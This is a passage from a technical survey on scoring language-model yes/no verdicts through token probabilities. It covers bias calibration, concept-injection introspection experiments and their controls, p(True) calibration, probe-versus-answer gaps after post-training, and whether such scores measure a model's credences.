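A cheaper kind of correction measures the habit on a prompt with nothing to judge. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues introduced it in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) under the name contextual calibration. The researcher replaces the question with filler such as "N/A", keeps the rest of the prompt, and reads the probabilities $P^0_{\text{yes}}$ and $P^0_{\text{no}}$. Dividing the real probabilities by these and renormalising gives

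$$R'=\frac{P_{\text{yes}}/P^0_{\text{yes}}}{P_{\text{yes}}/P^0_{\text{yes}}+P_{\text{no}}/P^0_{\text{no}}},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad L'=L-L^0,$$

where $L^0$ is the verdict log-odds on the filler prompt. Suppose the filler gives yes 0.30 and no 0.70, and a real question gives 0.40 and 0.60. The log-odds are −0.85 and −0.41, so the corrected value is 0.44. The corrected probability of yes is 0.61, and the verdict changes from no to yes.

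The correction assumes that an unbiased model would give even odds on the filler, and that the habit shifts a real question by the same amount as the filler. If the habit shifted the real question by only −0.30, the correct log-odds would be −0.11, and the new verdict of yes would be wrong. A chat model might also respond to "N/A" by asking for the question, and the baseline would then be a ratio of two small probabilities. Subtracting the same number from every question's log-odds can't change the questions' ranking, so the method could not have repaired the reversed-label results.

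Later methods measure the baseline on real questions. Batch calibration (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the average over a batch of unlabelled questions. This works if about half the true answers are yes. If 80% are, part of the average reflects genuine judgement, and subtracting it turns some correct yes verdicts into no. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) avoids this by averaging over about 100 labelled questions, half answered yes and half no.

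They compared all three on four sets of yes/no questions. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in percent and the change in percentage points after each correction.

| Questions | Version | Uncorrected | Filler prompt | Unlabelled batch | Balanced labelled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | base | 74.2 | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| Arithmetic | instruction-tuned | 78.8 | +3.2 | +5.2 | +5.8 |
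| Reading (bAbI) | base | 59.0 | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| Reading (bAbI) | instruction-tuned | 86.6 | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Properties of things (COMPS) | base | 79.0 | +6.9 | +8.5 | +8.0 |
| Properties of things (COMPS) | instruction-tuned | 86.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Everyday knowledge (EWoK) | base | 65.9 | +6.6 | +6.0 | +6.6 |
| Everyday knowledge (EWoK) | instruction-tuned | 75.0 | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

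The base model gained most where its bias was worst. On the reading questions, it gave the same answer 91% of the time, although half the correct answers were yes. The instruction-tuned version had less bias to remove and gained less. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, however, the filler prompt lowered the base model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14.0 points, depending on the subject area.

A baseline measured in one setting rarely works in another. Bhatt and Ivanova applied baselines from one dataset, model or prompt format to another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the improvement in both bias and accuracy. About 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, and about 10% of those between models or between prompt formats. They tested no models with more than 70 billion parameters. Asking each question in both wordings takes twice as many forward passes, but it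 measures the model's habit of saying yes or no on the question itself.

### The dispute over grammaticality questions

An exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* shows that a yes bias is hard to establish from one wording of the question. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT whether sentences were grammatically correct in English. They used 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked about each one ten times.

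Dentella and colleagues found that 74.7% of the models' answers were yes, with rates of 60.0% and 89.1% for the two GPT-3 versions and 75% for ChatGPT. Overall accuracy was 57.2%, and no model did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. The researchers concluded that the models were biased towards yes and lacked a human-like grasp of grammar.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* that the question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each sentence with a near-identical one that differed in the grammatical feature under test, and compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each. The grammatical sentence had the higher probability almost every time, except for sentences with clauses nested inside one another, on which people also scored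 below chance.

They also pointed out that the human participants had pressed C for correct or N for not correct, while the models had replied freely. When the models were given the human version of the prompt, the yes bias disappeared in all of them except the older GPT-3. The newer GPT-3 stayed near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people by the original study's scoring.

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that comparing pairs of sentences had replaced absolute judgements of single sentences with relative ones. The objection is sound for the yes bias. The model doesn't answer yes or no when two sentences are compared, so the comparison can show whether it distinguishes good grammar from bad, but not whether it says yes too often.

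The test with C and N is better evidence on that point. A high yes rate could have meant that the models were lenient about grammar, but a lenient model would have answered C just as often. The newer GPT-3 answered yes 89.1% of the time but didn't favor C in the same way, so leniency is unlikely to explain its yes rate. But the new prompt changed both the answer words and whether the model could reply at length, so the test doesn't show which of them caused the bias. Neither side asked the models whether the sentences were *ungrammatical*, which would have measured the preference for yes directly.

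## Comparing small changes in the probability of yes

A model can answer "no" under two conditions but give "yes" a slightly higher probability in one of them. Suppose the probability of yes is 0.2% in one condition and 0.3% in the other. Two forward passes are enough to measure this difference, while detecting it by sampling would take about 39,000 replies per condition. It is harder to decide how large the rise is and what caused it.

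### Points and log-odds

The same changes can come out in a different order depending on the scale.

| Change in the probability of yes | In percentage points | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% to 0.3% | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 0.20 |
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 0.41 |

In points, the rise from 50% to 55% is fifty times the rise from 0.2% to 0.3%. In log-odds, it is half as large. A small change $\Delta L$ in the log-odds changes a probability $p$ by about

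$$\Delta p\approx p(1-p)\,\Delta L.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at even odds and only 0.002 at a probability of 0.2%. The same small change in the logits therefore changes the probability about 125 times as much at even odds as at 0.2%.

Percentage points are the right scale for predicting how many more replies will say yes. A change in log-odds measures how far a condition moved the yes logit relative to the no logit, so log-odds are better for comparing questions that start from different probabilities. They are also more sensitive to rounding. A probability printed as 0.001% could be between 0.0005% and 0.0015%, a range of 1.1 in log-odds.

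### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Experiments on introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal states, depend heavily on this choice of scale. In concept injection, researchers find a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes for each token at each layer) that corresponds to a concept such as cats. They add this direction, called a steering vector, to the activations as the model runs, and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced the method. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 said yes and named the concept in about 20% of trials.

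In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) read the probability of yes instead of waiting for the model to say it. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

1. Compute a steering vector for each of nine concepts by comparing the model's activations on a request to talk about the concept with those on a request to talk about anything.
2. Give the model a first message, which explains that a researcher injects thoughts on half of the trials, and a fixed reply consisting only of "{ }". Add the vector in layers 21 to 42 of the network's 64 while the model processes both.
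3. Remove the vector. The model keeps stored results from the earlier tokens, called the key-value cache, and uses them when it processes later text.
4. Add a second message asking whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message.
5. Start the reply with "The answer is" and read the probabilities of yes and no for the next token.

The text is identical with and without the injection, so any difference in the probability of yes must come from the stored results. The model can't infer the injection from an odd reply of its own, because the researchers wrote the reply.

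Averaged over the nine concepts and ten versions of each vector, injection raised the probability of yes from 0.2% to 0.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the first message. It explained how a transformer, the type of network used here, can access its earlier states, and it included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%, an increase of 39.1 percentage points, or 4.4 in log-odds.

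The wording of the question mattered as much as the document. Asking whether a concept seemed "particularly salient" gave a balanced accuracy of 68% to 84%, depending on the document. Balanced accuracy is the average of the yes probability with injection and the no probability without it, so chance is 50%. Asking about an injected thought gave 50.1% with no document and about 70% with the document on introspection. However, a model could answer the salience question correctly just because the concept was still influencing it, without detecting that anyone had injected it.

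### What the document changed

The study grew out of a blog post, vgel.me's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, which gives the figures for a single "cat" vector. The last column of this table shows them converted to log-odds.

| Text added to the first message | Yes, no injection | Yes, "cat" injected | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150% | 0.522% | 0.4 | 1.25 |
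| Document on introspection | 0.757% | 53.125% | 52.4 | 5.00 |
| Same document, wrong location given for the injection | 3.296% | 22.266% | 19.0 | 2.13 |
| Filler text of the same length | 0.020% | 4.199% | 4.2 | 5.39 |

Injection raised the probability of yes by far fewer percentage points with meaningless filler than with the document, but its effect in log-odds was slightly larger with the filler. The two measures differ because the document made yes more probable even without injection. From that starting probability of 0.757%, a rise of 5 in log-odds was enough to reach 53%.

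vgel.me takes the drop from 53% to 4% as a sign that the longer prompt doesn't fully explain the document's effect. That is true of how often the model would say yes. But length could explain most of the increase in log-odds, because both long texts gave the researchers more tokens to alter. These are figures for one vector, and the averages over nine concepts may differ.

Rounding makes the smallest changes hard to interpret. The log-odds changes in the table are all close to multiples of 0.125, the spacing of 16-bit logits described earlier. For a "bread" vector with no added text, the probability of yes rose from 0.150% to 0.193%, an increase of 0.25 in log-odds. Rounding alone could produce almost all of this rise.

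### The controls

An injection might raise the probability of yes on every question, not just those about the model's internal state. To test this, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues kept the injection and asked 34 other questions. The probability of yes changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on average for 24 questions with obvious answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. It changed by up to 8.0 points for six debatable questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and by up to 25.8 points for four that confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, it changed more for the confusing questions than for the question about injected thoughts, but this was not the case when the prompt included the document on introspection.

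They also replaced the concept vectors with random noise of the same size. Over 16 prompts, noise raised the probability of yes by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. Under one prompt, noise raised it by 10.9 points and the concept vectors by 45.1. The size of the disturbance alone therefore can't explain the effect. But this test doesn't rule out that meaningful directions in general raise the probability of yes, since later layers may respond to those and largely ignore random ones.

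In another test, the model had to pick the injected concept from a numbered list, which the researchers shuffled between trials. They read the digit probabilities at layer 62 because the signal weakened in the last two layers. They then calculated mutual information, which measures how much the model's choice reveals about the concept. It is 0 bits if the choice is unrelated to the concept and 3.17 bits if the model always picks the right one of the nine concepts. Mutual information was 0.61 bits with no document and 1.05 bits with the document on introspection. The highest value for any prompt was 1.66 bits.

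A bias towards yes can't explain how a model picks the right number from a shuffled list. But success varied widely between concepts. With the document on introspection, the probability of the right number was 99.7% for programming and 0.4% for cats. Programming was also a common wrong choice, and the model gave it an average probability of 43% over all nine concepts. In the blog post, injecting the "cat" vector with the same document made yes more probable than no, so a model may report an injection without being able to identify it.

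The document had opposite effects on two larger models. On Qwen2.5-72B, it raised balanced accuracy from 55% to 88.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, it lowered balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, because the probability of yes was then 97% even without an injection. These figures imply that the probability of yes with an injection was about 73%, so when the document was present, injecting a concept made this model less likely to answer that it had detected one.

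### The case for a general effect on yes

Godet argued in *Introspection or confusion?* that almost any disturbance would bring a strongly negative yes/no logit difference closer to zero. A model that is nearly certain of "no" becomes less certain when disturbed, so "yes" becomes more probable regardless of the question. He asked for control data in logits because Lindsey had reported only that injection did not make Claude say yes to unrelated questions.

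Counting yes and no answers can miss a large shift in the log-odds of yes. Suppose the log-odds start at −12 for an unrelated question and −4 for a question about an injected thought. Adding 5 to both raises the probability of yes from 0.0006% to 0.09% on the first and from 1.8% to 73% on the second. Only the second answer changes from no to yes, although the log-odds rose equally. Newer studies still count answers. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which tests image-reading models, injection never changed a correct no to yes on 100 unrelated questions with the main model. This shows that injection didn't make the model say yes to everything, but an increase in the log-odds of yes across all questions could have gone unnoticed.

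The remedy is to compare the changes in log-odds on the two kinds of question:

$$D=\left(L^{\text{injected}}_{\text{detection}}-L^{\text{normal}}_{\text{detection}}\right)-\left(L^{\text{injected}}_{\text{control}}-L^{\text{normal}}_{\text{control}}\right).$$

A value near zero means that injection moved both questions equally.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured this on Llama 3.1 8B. They added a vector at the tokens of one sentence and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought there. The strongest injection at the earliest layer raised the log-odds of yes from −3.96 to −0.77, a rise of 3.19, and the probability of yes from about 2% to 32%. The same injection raised the log-odds by 3.22 on unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes had a correlation of 0.999, and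 $D$ averaged −0.01. A rise nearly as large as the one in *Latent Introspection* therefore gave no evidence that this model had detected anything.

The post *Introspection or entropy?* reports a similar comparison for 14 open models, with 50 concepts. The average $D$ was 0.013 (95% interval −0.138 to 0.163), but $D$ varied widely between models. It was +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and −2.83 for one with 32 billion. The post's explanation, like Godet's, is that injection pushes the log-odds towards zero, so they move further for a question where they start more negative.

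This explanation also makes $D$ hard to interpret. If injection halved all log-odds, a detection question starting at −4 would rise by 2 and a control starting at −10 would rise by 5. $D$ would be −3, even though injection had halved the log-odds of both questions. Control questions therefore need to start at log-odds close to the detection question's, and obvious factual questions rarely do.

The post also tested this explanation by reversing the questions. If injection pushes log-odds towards zero, a question such as "Is the Earth round?" should move towards no. It did in several models, but moved towards yes in others, such as Gemma 1B. Plotting every question by its starting point showed the pattern more clearly. Large gaps between yes and no shrank, whichever answer the model initially favoured.

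A further test injected either the concept named in the question or a very different one. For example, the model had to say whether it detected a thought about oceans when the injected concept was masquerades. The probability of yes did not differ significantly between matching and mismatched concepts in any model, so whatever raised it did not depend on the concept in the question. The post attributes correct naming of the injected concept to the vector itself, which was still active while the model answered and made related words more probable.

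### How well the controls answer the objections

One of the researchers behind *Latent Introspection* replied in the post's comments that the two experiments alter the activations at different times. The table compares the timing in the three experiments.

| Study | When the vector was active | Scale of the comparison with unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | First message and fixed reply only | Mainly points |
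| Hahami and colleagues | One sentence of the prompt only | Log-odds |
| *Introspection or entropy?* | Through the question and the answer | Log-odds |

Removing the vector before the question rules out the possibility that it directly makes the concept's name more probable as the model writes. It may also reduce the disturbance at the answer. But it doesn't address the finding of Hahami and colleagues, who also altered only part of the prompt and still saw the probability of yes rise equally on both kinds of question. Their strongest effects came from altering the earliest layers of a smaller model, whereas Pearson-Vogel and colleagues altered the middle third of a larger one, so the finding may not apply to the latter experiment.

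The results on unrelated questions in *Latent Introspection* are good evidence that injection does not strongly pull log-odds towards zero. With the document, injection moved the log-odds on the detection question from −4.8 to −0.4, about 8% of their original size. The same proportional change on an unrelated question would raise a yes probability of 0.001% to about 27%, but the observed rise was only 0.2 percentage points.

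They are weaker evidence against a constant push. Adding 4.4 to the log-odds of that question would raise yes from 0.001% to only 0.08%, well within the 0.2 points. In the blog post, with the document on introspection, the "cat" vector raised the average probability of yes on unrelated questions from 0.001% to 0.005%. That is a rise of about 1.6 in log-odds (at most 2.4 allowing for rounding), compared with 5.0 on the detection question. For "bread", the rise was about 1.1 on unrelated questions and 3.5 on the detection question. The push on unrelated questions was therefore substantial, but it doesn't account for the whole rise on the detection question. This comparison covers only two vectors and averages the probabilities over questions before taking log-odds.

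The rise from 0.2% to 0.3% without the document is much weaker evidence of detection. It is only 0.1 percentage points, which is within the range that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues call negligible on unrelated questions. The same rise is 0.41 in log-odds, and a constant shift of that size on the unrelated questions would be too small to notice in percentage points. The rise may reflect detection, but the controls don't distinguish that from a general shift toward yes.

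Tasks that don't have yes as an answer avoid this problem. Hahami and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B that one of ten sentences had an injected thought and had it fill in that sentence's number. With the best layer and strength, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It could also identify the stronger of two injections up to 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. The same model's yes/no answers had shown no specific effect, so a failed yes/no test doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, used a similar task in which "no intervention" was also an option. In three model families, they found one group of network components that influenced whether the model reported a change and another that helped select the change's position.

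### Replications in larger models

A general effect on the probability of yes may matter less in larger models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) repeats the objection for small models but says it may not apply to models as large as Claude Opus 4.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. At the best injection layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model reported one in the trials without injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). On most unrelated questions that the models normally answered with no, injection produced yes in under 3% of replies.

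Control questions framed like the detection question are a harder test than questions about breathing underwater, and they gave less reassuring results. When Lederman and Mahowald asked whether *another* model had received an injection, the yes rate at many layers was as high as when they asked the model about itself. At one of the better settings, Qwen said that it could feel hands 29% of the time and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. The rates for injected thoughts were higher at these settings, so the false claims account for only part of the effect.

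They also examined the ratio of yes to no inside the network, which avoids the problem with percentage points. When the model denied an injection, the ratio in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as it was without an injection. On unrelated questions, injection lowered the ratio at most layers. This is the best evidence that the effect in these models is specific to the question, though it comes from intermediate layers rather than the answer.

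In most of their experiments, the vector stayed active during the reply. When they stopped it at the end of the prompt, Qwen reported injections about as often but named the right concept much less often, particularly for injections in later layers. This supports the post's explanation of how models name the concept, but also shows that detection doesn't depend on altering the activations during the answer. The vector was still active during the question, unlike in *Latent Introspection*.

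The result for Llama 405B is disputed. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* reports no detections in 400 trials, with injections at layers 70 to 100. Lederman and Mahowald got their highest rate from an earlier layer, so the choice of layer may explain some of the disagreement.

### What a change in a rare yes can establish

*Latent Introspection* used the same text in both conditions, so a reliable change in the probability of "yes" means that information about the injection reached the output, even when "no" remains far more probable. In a post about the paper, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues reasonably argue that such a change can reveal a process that other parts of the network suppress.

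The information may indicate only that something is unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reported altered activations when the researchers had manipulated the input text instead. Lederman and Mahowald add that success with the list of concepts shows only that the vector's effects persisted, since a concept can influence a model without the model recognising that someone injected it.

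Even when an injection raises the probability of yes from 0.2% to 0.3%, the model still answers no about 997 times in 1,000 when sampled at temperature 1, and every time under greedy decoding. If half of all trials had an injection, a sampled yes would come from a trial with an injection 60% of the time, since 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) is 0.60. A sampled no would be correct barely more than half the time.

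With the document, a sampled yes would be right 98% of the time, because yes was so rare without an injection. A sampled no would still be right only 62% of the time. The 39.9% is an average of probabilities, not the share of concepts for which yes was the most likely answer. In the blog post's figures with the document, yes was the most likely answer for "cat", at 53%, but reached only 20% for "bread", where greedy decoding would still have answered no.

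## What the score shows about correctness and belief

A yes/no score can predict whether an answer is right even if the model has no beliefs. Testing those predictions requires only questions with known answers. It is harder to test whether the score measures belief, because nobody has a list of the model's beliefs to compare it with.

### p(True) and calibration

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced the p(True) score in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They sampled an answer from a model, then asked the model to judge it in a new prompt, with the same "(A) True" and "(B) False" options that LM-Polygraph later used. But they read the probabilities of the two labels, not of the word "True".

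Their main models were base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They first tested calibration on answers from existing multiple-choice questions in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, before asking the models to judge their own answers. They asked about each question's correct answer and one wrong answer picked at random. The largest model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident, and calibration generally improved with model size.

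Format made a large difference. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the models did best when the prompt labeled the options with letters and had the models answer with a letter. Adding five worked examples improved calibration further. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

Models were worse at judging their own answers. Without worked examples, p(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its sampled answers and asking about one of them helped more with short answers than with long ones such as programs. For the largest model, answers with a p(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall. Models of every size were better at judging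 the answers of smaller models than their own, perhaps because a model's own mistakes seem plausible to it.

In a brief experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The probabilities looked badly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. For a yes/no score with one token for each answer, this temperature changes 0.99 to 0.86 and 0.90 to 0.71. Because it leaves 0.50 unchanged, temperature can correct overconfidence but not a bias toward yes, which requires a shift in the log-odds.

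The results described above for newer models are mixed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a small calibration error on exam questions for at least one instruction-tuned model, so later training doesn't always ruin calibration. But the forecasts in Guo and colleagues' study were poor probability estimates.

Calibration also depends on how many of the proposed answers are right. In the BIG-bench test, half were. Suppose a score $R$ is calibrated on such a balanced set, and a researcher then uses it where only a share $\pi$ of the proposed answers are right. If right and wrong answers each get the same spread of scores as before, then

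$$\text{odds that the answer is right}=\frac{R}{1-R}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

With $\pi=0.1$, a score of 0.75 gives odds of 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3, so an answer with that score is right only 25% of the time.

A change of subject can similarly worsen the ranking. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output on their models to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, before it had proposed any answer. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but 0.606 on completing short stories. Since even a score trained to predict correctness can lose this much accuracy on new material, a score not trained for this needs retesting there too.

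### Answers worse than the information inside

A score near chance can mean that the model lacks the relevant information, or that it has the information but the information doesn't affect its answer. Laubrock tried to distinguish these two cases by asking models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters.

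The prompt asked for one word, "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI), and the score was the log probability of "KI" minus that of "Mensch". Each word's probability included its forms with and without a leading space. Laubrock averaged the score over both orders of the two options and excluded conditions with an answer mass below 30% from the statistical comparisons. The study used six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions, which had gone through instruction tuning and any later stages. Both versions received the same plain prompt, so the chat template could not cause a difference between them.

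For comparison, Laubrock trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's internal states as input. Two thirds of the way through the network, the median probe had an AUROC of 0.83 on the chats, 0.97 on the newspaper segments and over 0.99 on the summaries. The models' own answers did far worse. The table gives examples, converted to AUROC from the sensitivity measure Laubrock reports.

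| Model | Texts | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Textbook summaries | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Chat messages | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | Newspaper segments | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | Newspaper segments | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Textbook summaries | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Chat messages | 0.48 | 0.58 |

Post-training made the ranking worse in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average drop was equivalent to AUROC falling from 0.50, which is chance, to about 0.41. The size of the drop varied a good deal with the prompt, but the average across three prompts was similar, and the ranking got worse in 39 of 54 comparisons.

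An AUROC of 0.24 means that the Qwen3 model usually gave human texts higher scores for "KI" than it gave AI texts. A constant preference for "Mensch" can't produce this result. The pattern could easily have been missing from the model's written answers, because in 23 of 36 conditions the models preferred the same answer for more than 95% of the texts.

The models' representations of the texts changed less than their answers did. Probes that Laubrock fitted to a base model's states at the text's own tokens worked almost as well on the post-trained version. Many of these probes had the maximum score, which could hide a small loss, but the result also held for the chats, where a loss would have been visible. At the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, probes transferred from the base model failed badly in the upper layers. New probes fitted to the post-trained models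 could still separate the texts at that position, though less well than before post-training in four of the six families.

Copying internal states between versions of the model gave more direct evidence. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example dialogues, had lowered Apertus's AUROC on the summaries from 0.62 to 0.49. When Laubrock replaced the fine-tuned model's states for the text with the base model's, halfway through the network, the AUROC stayed near chance at 0.47. Replacing the states for the question and answer cue instead raised it to 0.61. Putting the fine-tuned model's question states into the base model lowered the base model's AUROC to 0.38. So by mid-network, the difference in AUROC came from how each version processed the question.

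In lower layers, the separation was less clear. The text's states accounted for part of the difference in Apertus, up to 64% at some layers, but none of it in OLMo 2. Post-training therefore changed Apertus's representation of the text to some extent.

Post-training also improved one kind of verdict. Laubrock asked the models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models, but the Apertus base model's answers had an AUROC of 0.27 and OLMo 2's had 0.71. After post-training, these scores rose to nearly 1.00 and 0.99. The fine-tuning data for both models contained thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true, but a search found none to judge whether a text came from an AI.

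Laubrock tested whether such data could set the direction by fine-tuning OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 German news texts labelled as human or AI. With correct labels, the AUROC was 0.94 on the newspaper segments and 0.84 on the summaries, compared with 0.48 and 0.51 with random labels. On the chats, it was 0.34 with correct labels and 0.44 with random ones. The model had learned the features that mark AI writing in news, which tend to mark human writing in these chats. The experiment doesn't explain the original decline, because training on the conversations alone did not reproduce it.

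The missed information was also fairly simple. A classifier that counted words reached 0.89 on the chats, so the probes' results did not require a deep understanding of authorship. Larger models may rank messages better. In a pilot, four commercial models each labeled at most 16% of the AI-written chat messages as AI, but Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence still ranked the messages with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt. Its ranking was useful but its threshold was badly placed, whereas the smaller models often ranked the messages backwards.

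A poor score on next-token verdicts is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information. The authorship results don't show that the models believed one thing and wrote another, because a probe can find information that the model never uses as a judgement.

### Whether the score is a degree of confidence

Researchers often say that a model is, for example, 75% confident of a claim. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) examine what would justify such statements. They argue that researchers usually mean them literally, as claims about the model's credences (its degrees of confidence in propositions). They also argue that it is plausible but unproven that language models have credences, and that current methods may fail to measure them even if they exist.

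Calibration alone can't settle whether the score measures a degree of belief. A calibrated score can be useful to a forecaster whatever produces it, and a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, a possibility that Keeling and Street take from earlier work by Stephanie Lin and colleagues. Probes can predict which statements are true from a model's internal states, but this is also weak evidence. A state could carry that information without being a belief, or it could only mark statements as true or false, without degrees of confidence.

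Even if models have credences, a researcher still needs a rule for deriving them from token probabilities. Keeling and Street consider and reject three such rules, which correspond closely to the scores defined at the start.

| Proposed credence | Score | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token "Yes" | Probability of one token | "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the claim |
| Total probability of all affirming tokens | $P_{\text{yes}}$ | Irrelevant tokens take some of the probability, so yes and no don't add up to 1 |
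| That total as a share of yes and no | $R$ | "Probably" and "unsure" also express an attitude, and this rule ignores them |

The objection to $R$ is correct in principle, but it matters less in practice the closer the answer mass is to 1. Suppose yes has a probability of 0.70, no has 0.18 and "probably" has 0.12. $R$ is then 0.80. If we count "probably" as a credence between 0.5 and 1 and average over the three tokens, weighted by their probabilities, the result is between 0.76 and 0.82.

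But a high mass doesn't fully answer the objection. Requiring a one-word answer suppresses hedges, so a model that would have written "probably" has to choose between "yes" and "no". Averaging over the tokens also assumes the disputed claim that the probability of writing "yes" is a sensible weight for a credence.

Another difficulty is that $R$ changes with temperature, whereas a credence should not depend on a setting the user picks. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, normally 1, is the one non-arbitrary choice. This is reasonable for a base model but less convincing for Kadavath and colleagues' models trained with human feedback, whose probabilities matched their accuracy only at a temperature of about 2.5. The same answer could be reported as 0.99 at temperature 1 or 0.86 at 2.5, and Keeling and Street's argument gives little reason to call 0.99 the model's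 real confidence when 0.86 predicts its errors better.

They also point out that two questions with the same meaning can get different probabilities. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" should reveal the same credence, so a rule that uses only one of them has to choose it arbitrarily. The effect of wording can be large, as it was for Huang and colleagues' moral questions.

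This seems the most serious of the objections, but it doesn't show that the model has no credence. People's answers change with wording too, and Levinstein and Herrmann note in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that some economists explain such effects by the information a wording conveys. Averaging over many wordings would make the score less arbitrary, though Keeling and Street would still want a reason to think that the average tracks a credence. At a minimum, a claim about confidence should include the spread across wordings as well as the average. If a model's scores range from 0.3 to 0.9 under rewordings that keep the meaning, its answers don't reveal a single confidence level.

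### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for treating something inside a model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A system can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more sense it makes to describe it in terms of belief.

They reject the argument that a model can't have beliefs because its training only rewards predicting text. They reply that evolution rewarded reproduction, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. They consider whether any model does so an empirical question and accept that the answer could be no.

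Their standards apply to internal representations, but most of them can also serve as tests of a next-token verdict.

Accuracy requires the candidate belief to be mostly right about things the model should know. A verdict can easily meet this standard on simple questions. OLMo 2 and Apertus ranked plain statements about city locations almost perfectly, before and after post-training. For degrees of confidence, Herrmann and Levinstein ask for a good result on a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which rewards a forecaster for reporting an honest probability. Accuracy alone can't identify a belief, because other properties coincide with truth on any test set whose answers are settled. For example, a score that tracked what most Western people believe would also do well.

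Scores for related claims are coherent only if they follow the rules of probability. Suppose a model gives 0.90 to a claim and 0.30 to its negation. These scores can't both be probabilities of truth, because they add up to 1.20 instead of 1. A bias toward "yes" might explain the excess. Using half the difference between the two log-odds as the claim's corrected log-odds gives 0.82 for the claim and 0.18 for its negation. Combining different claims provides a harder test. If two claims score 0.9 and 0.8, the claim that both are true must score between 0.7 and 0.8.

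A constant shift in the log-odds cannot correct every failure, because it does not change how statements are ranked. The Apertus base model ranked plain statements about cities almost perfectly but ranked their negations in the wrong order. Its verdicts were accurate for the plain statements but systematically wrong for the negations, which is hard to reconcile with a single set of beliefs about where the cities are.

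Laubrock also ran a test that bears on coherence. The prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI. For an ideal judge, this raises the log-odds of "AI" by the same amount on every text:

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}-\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8}=\ln 16\approx 2.77.$$

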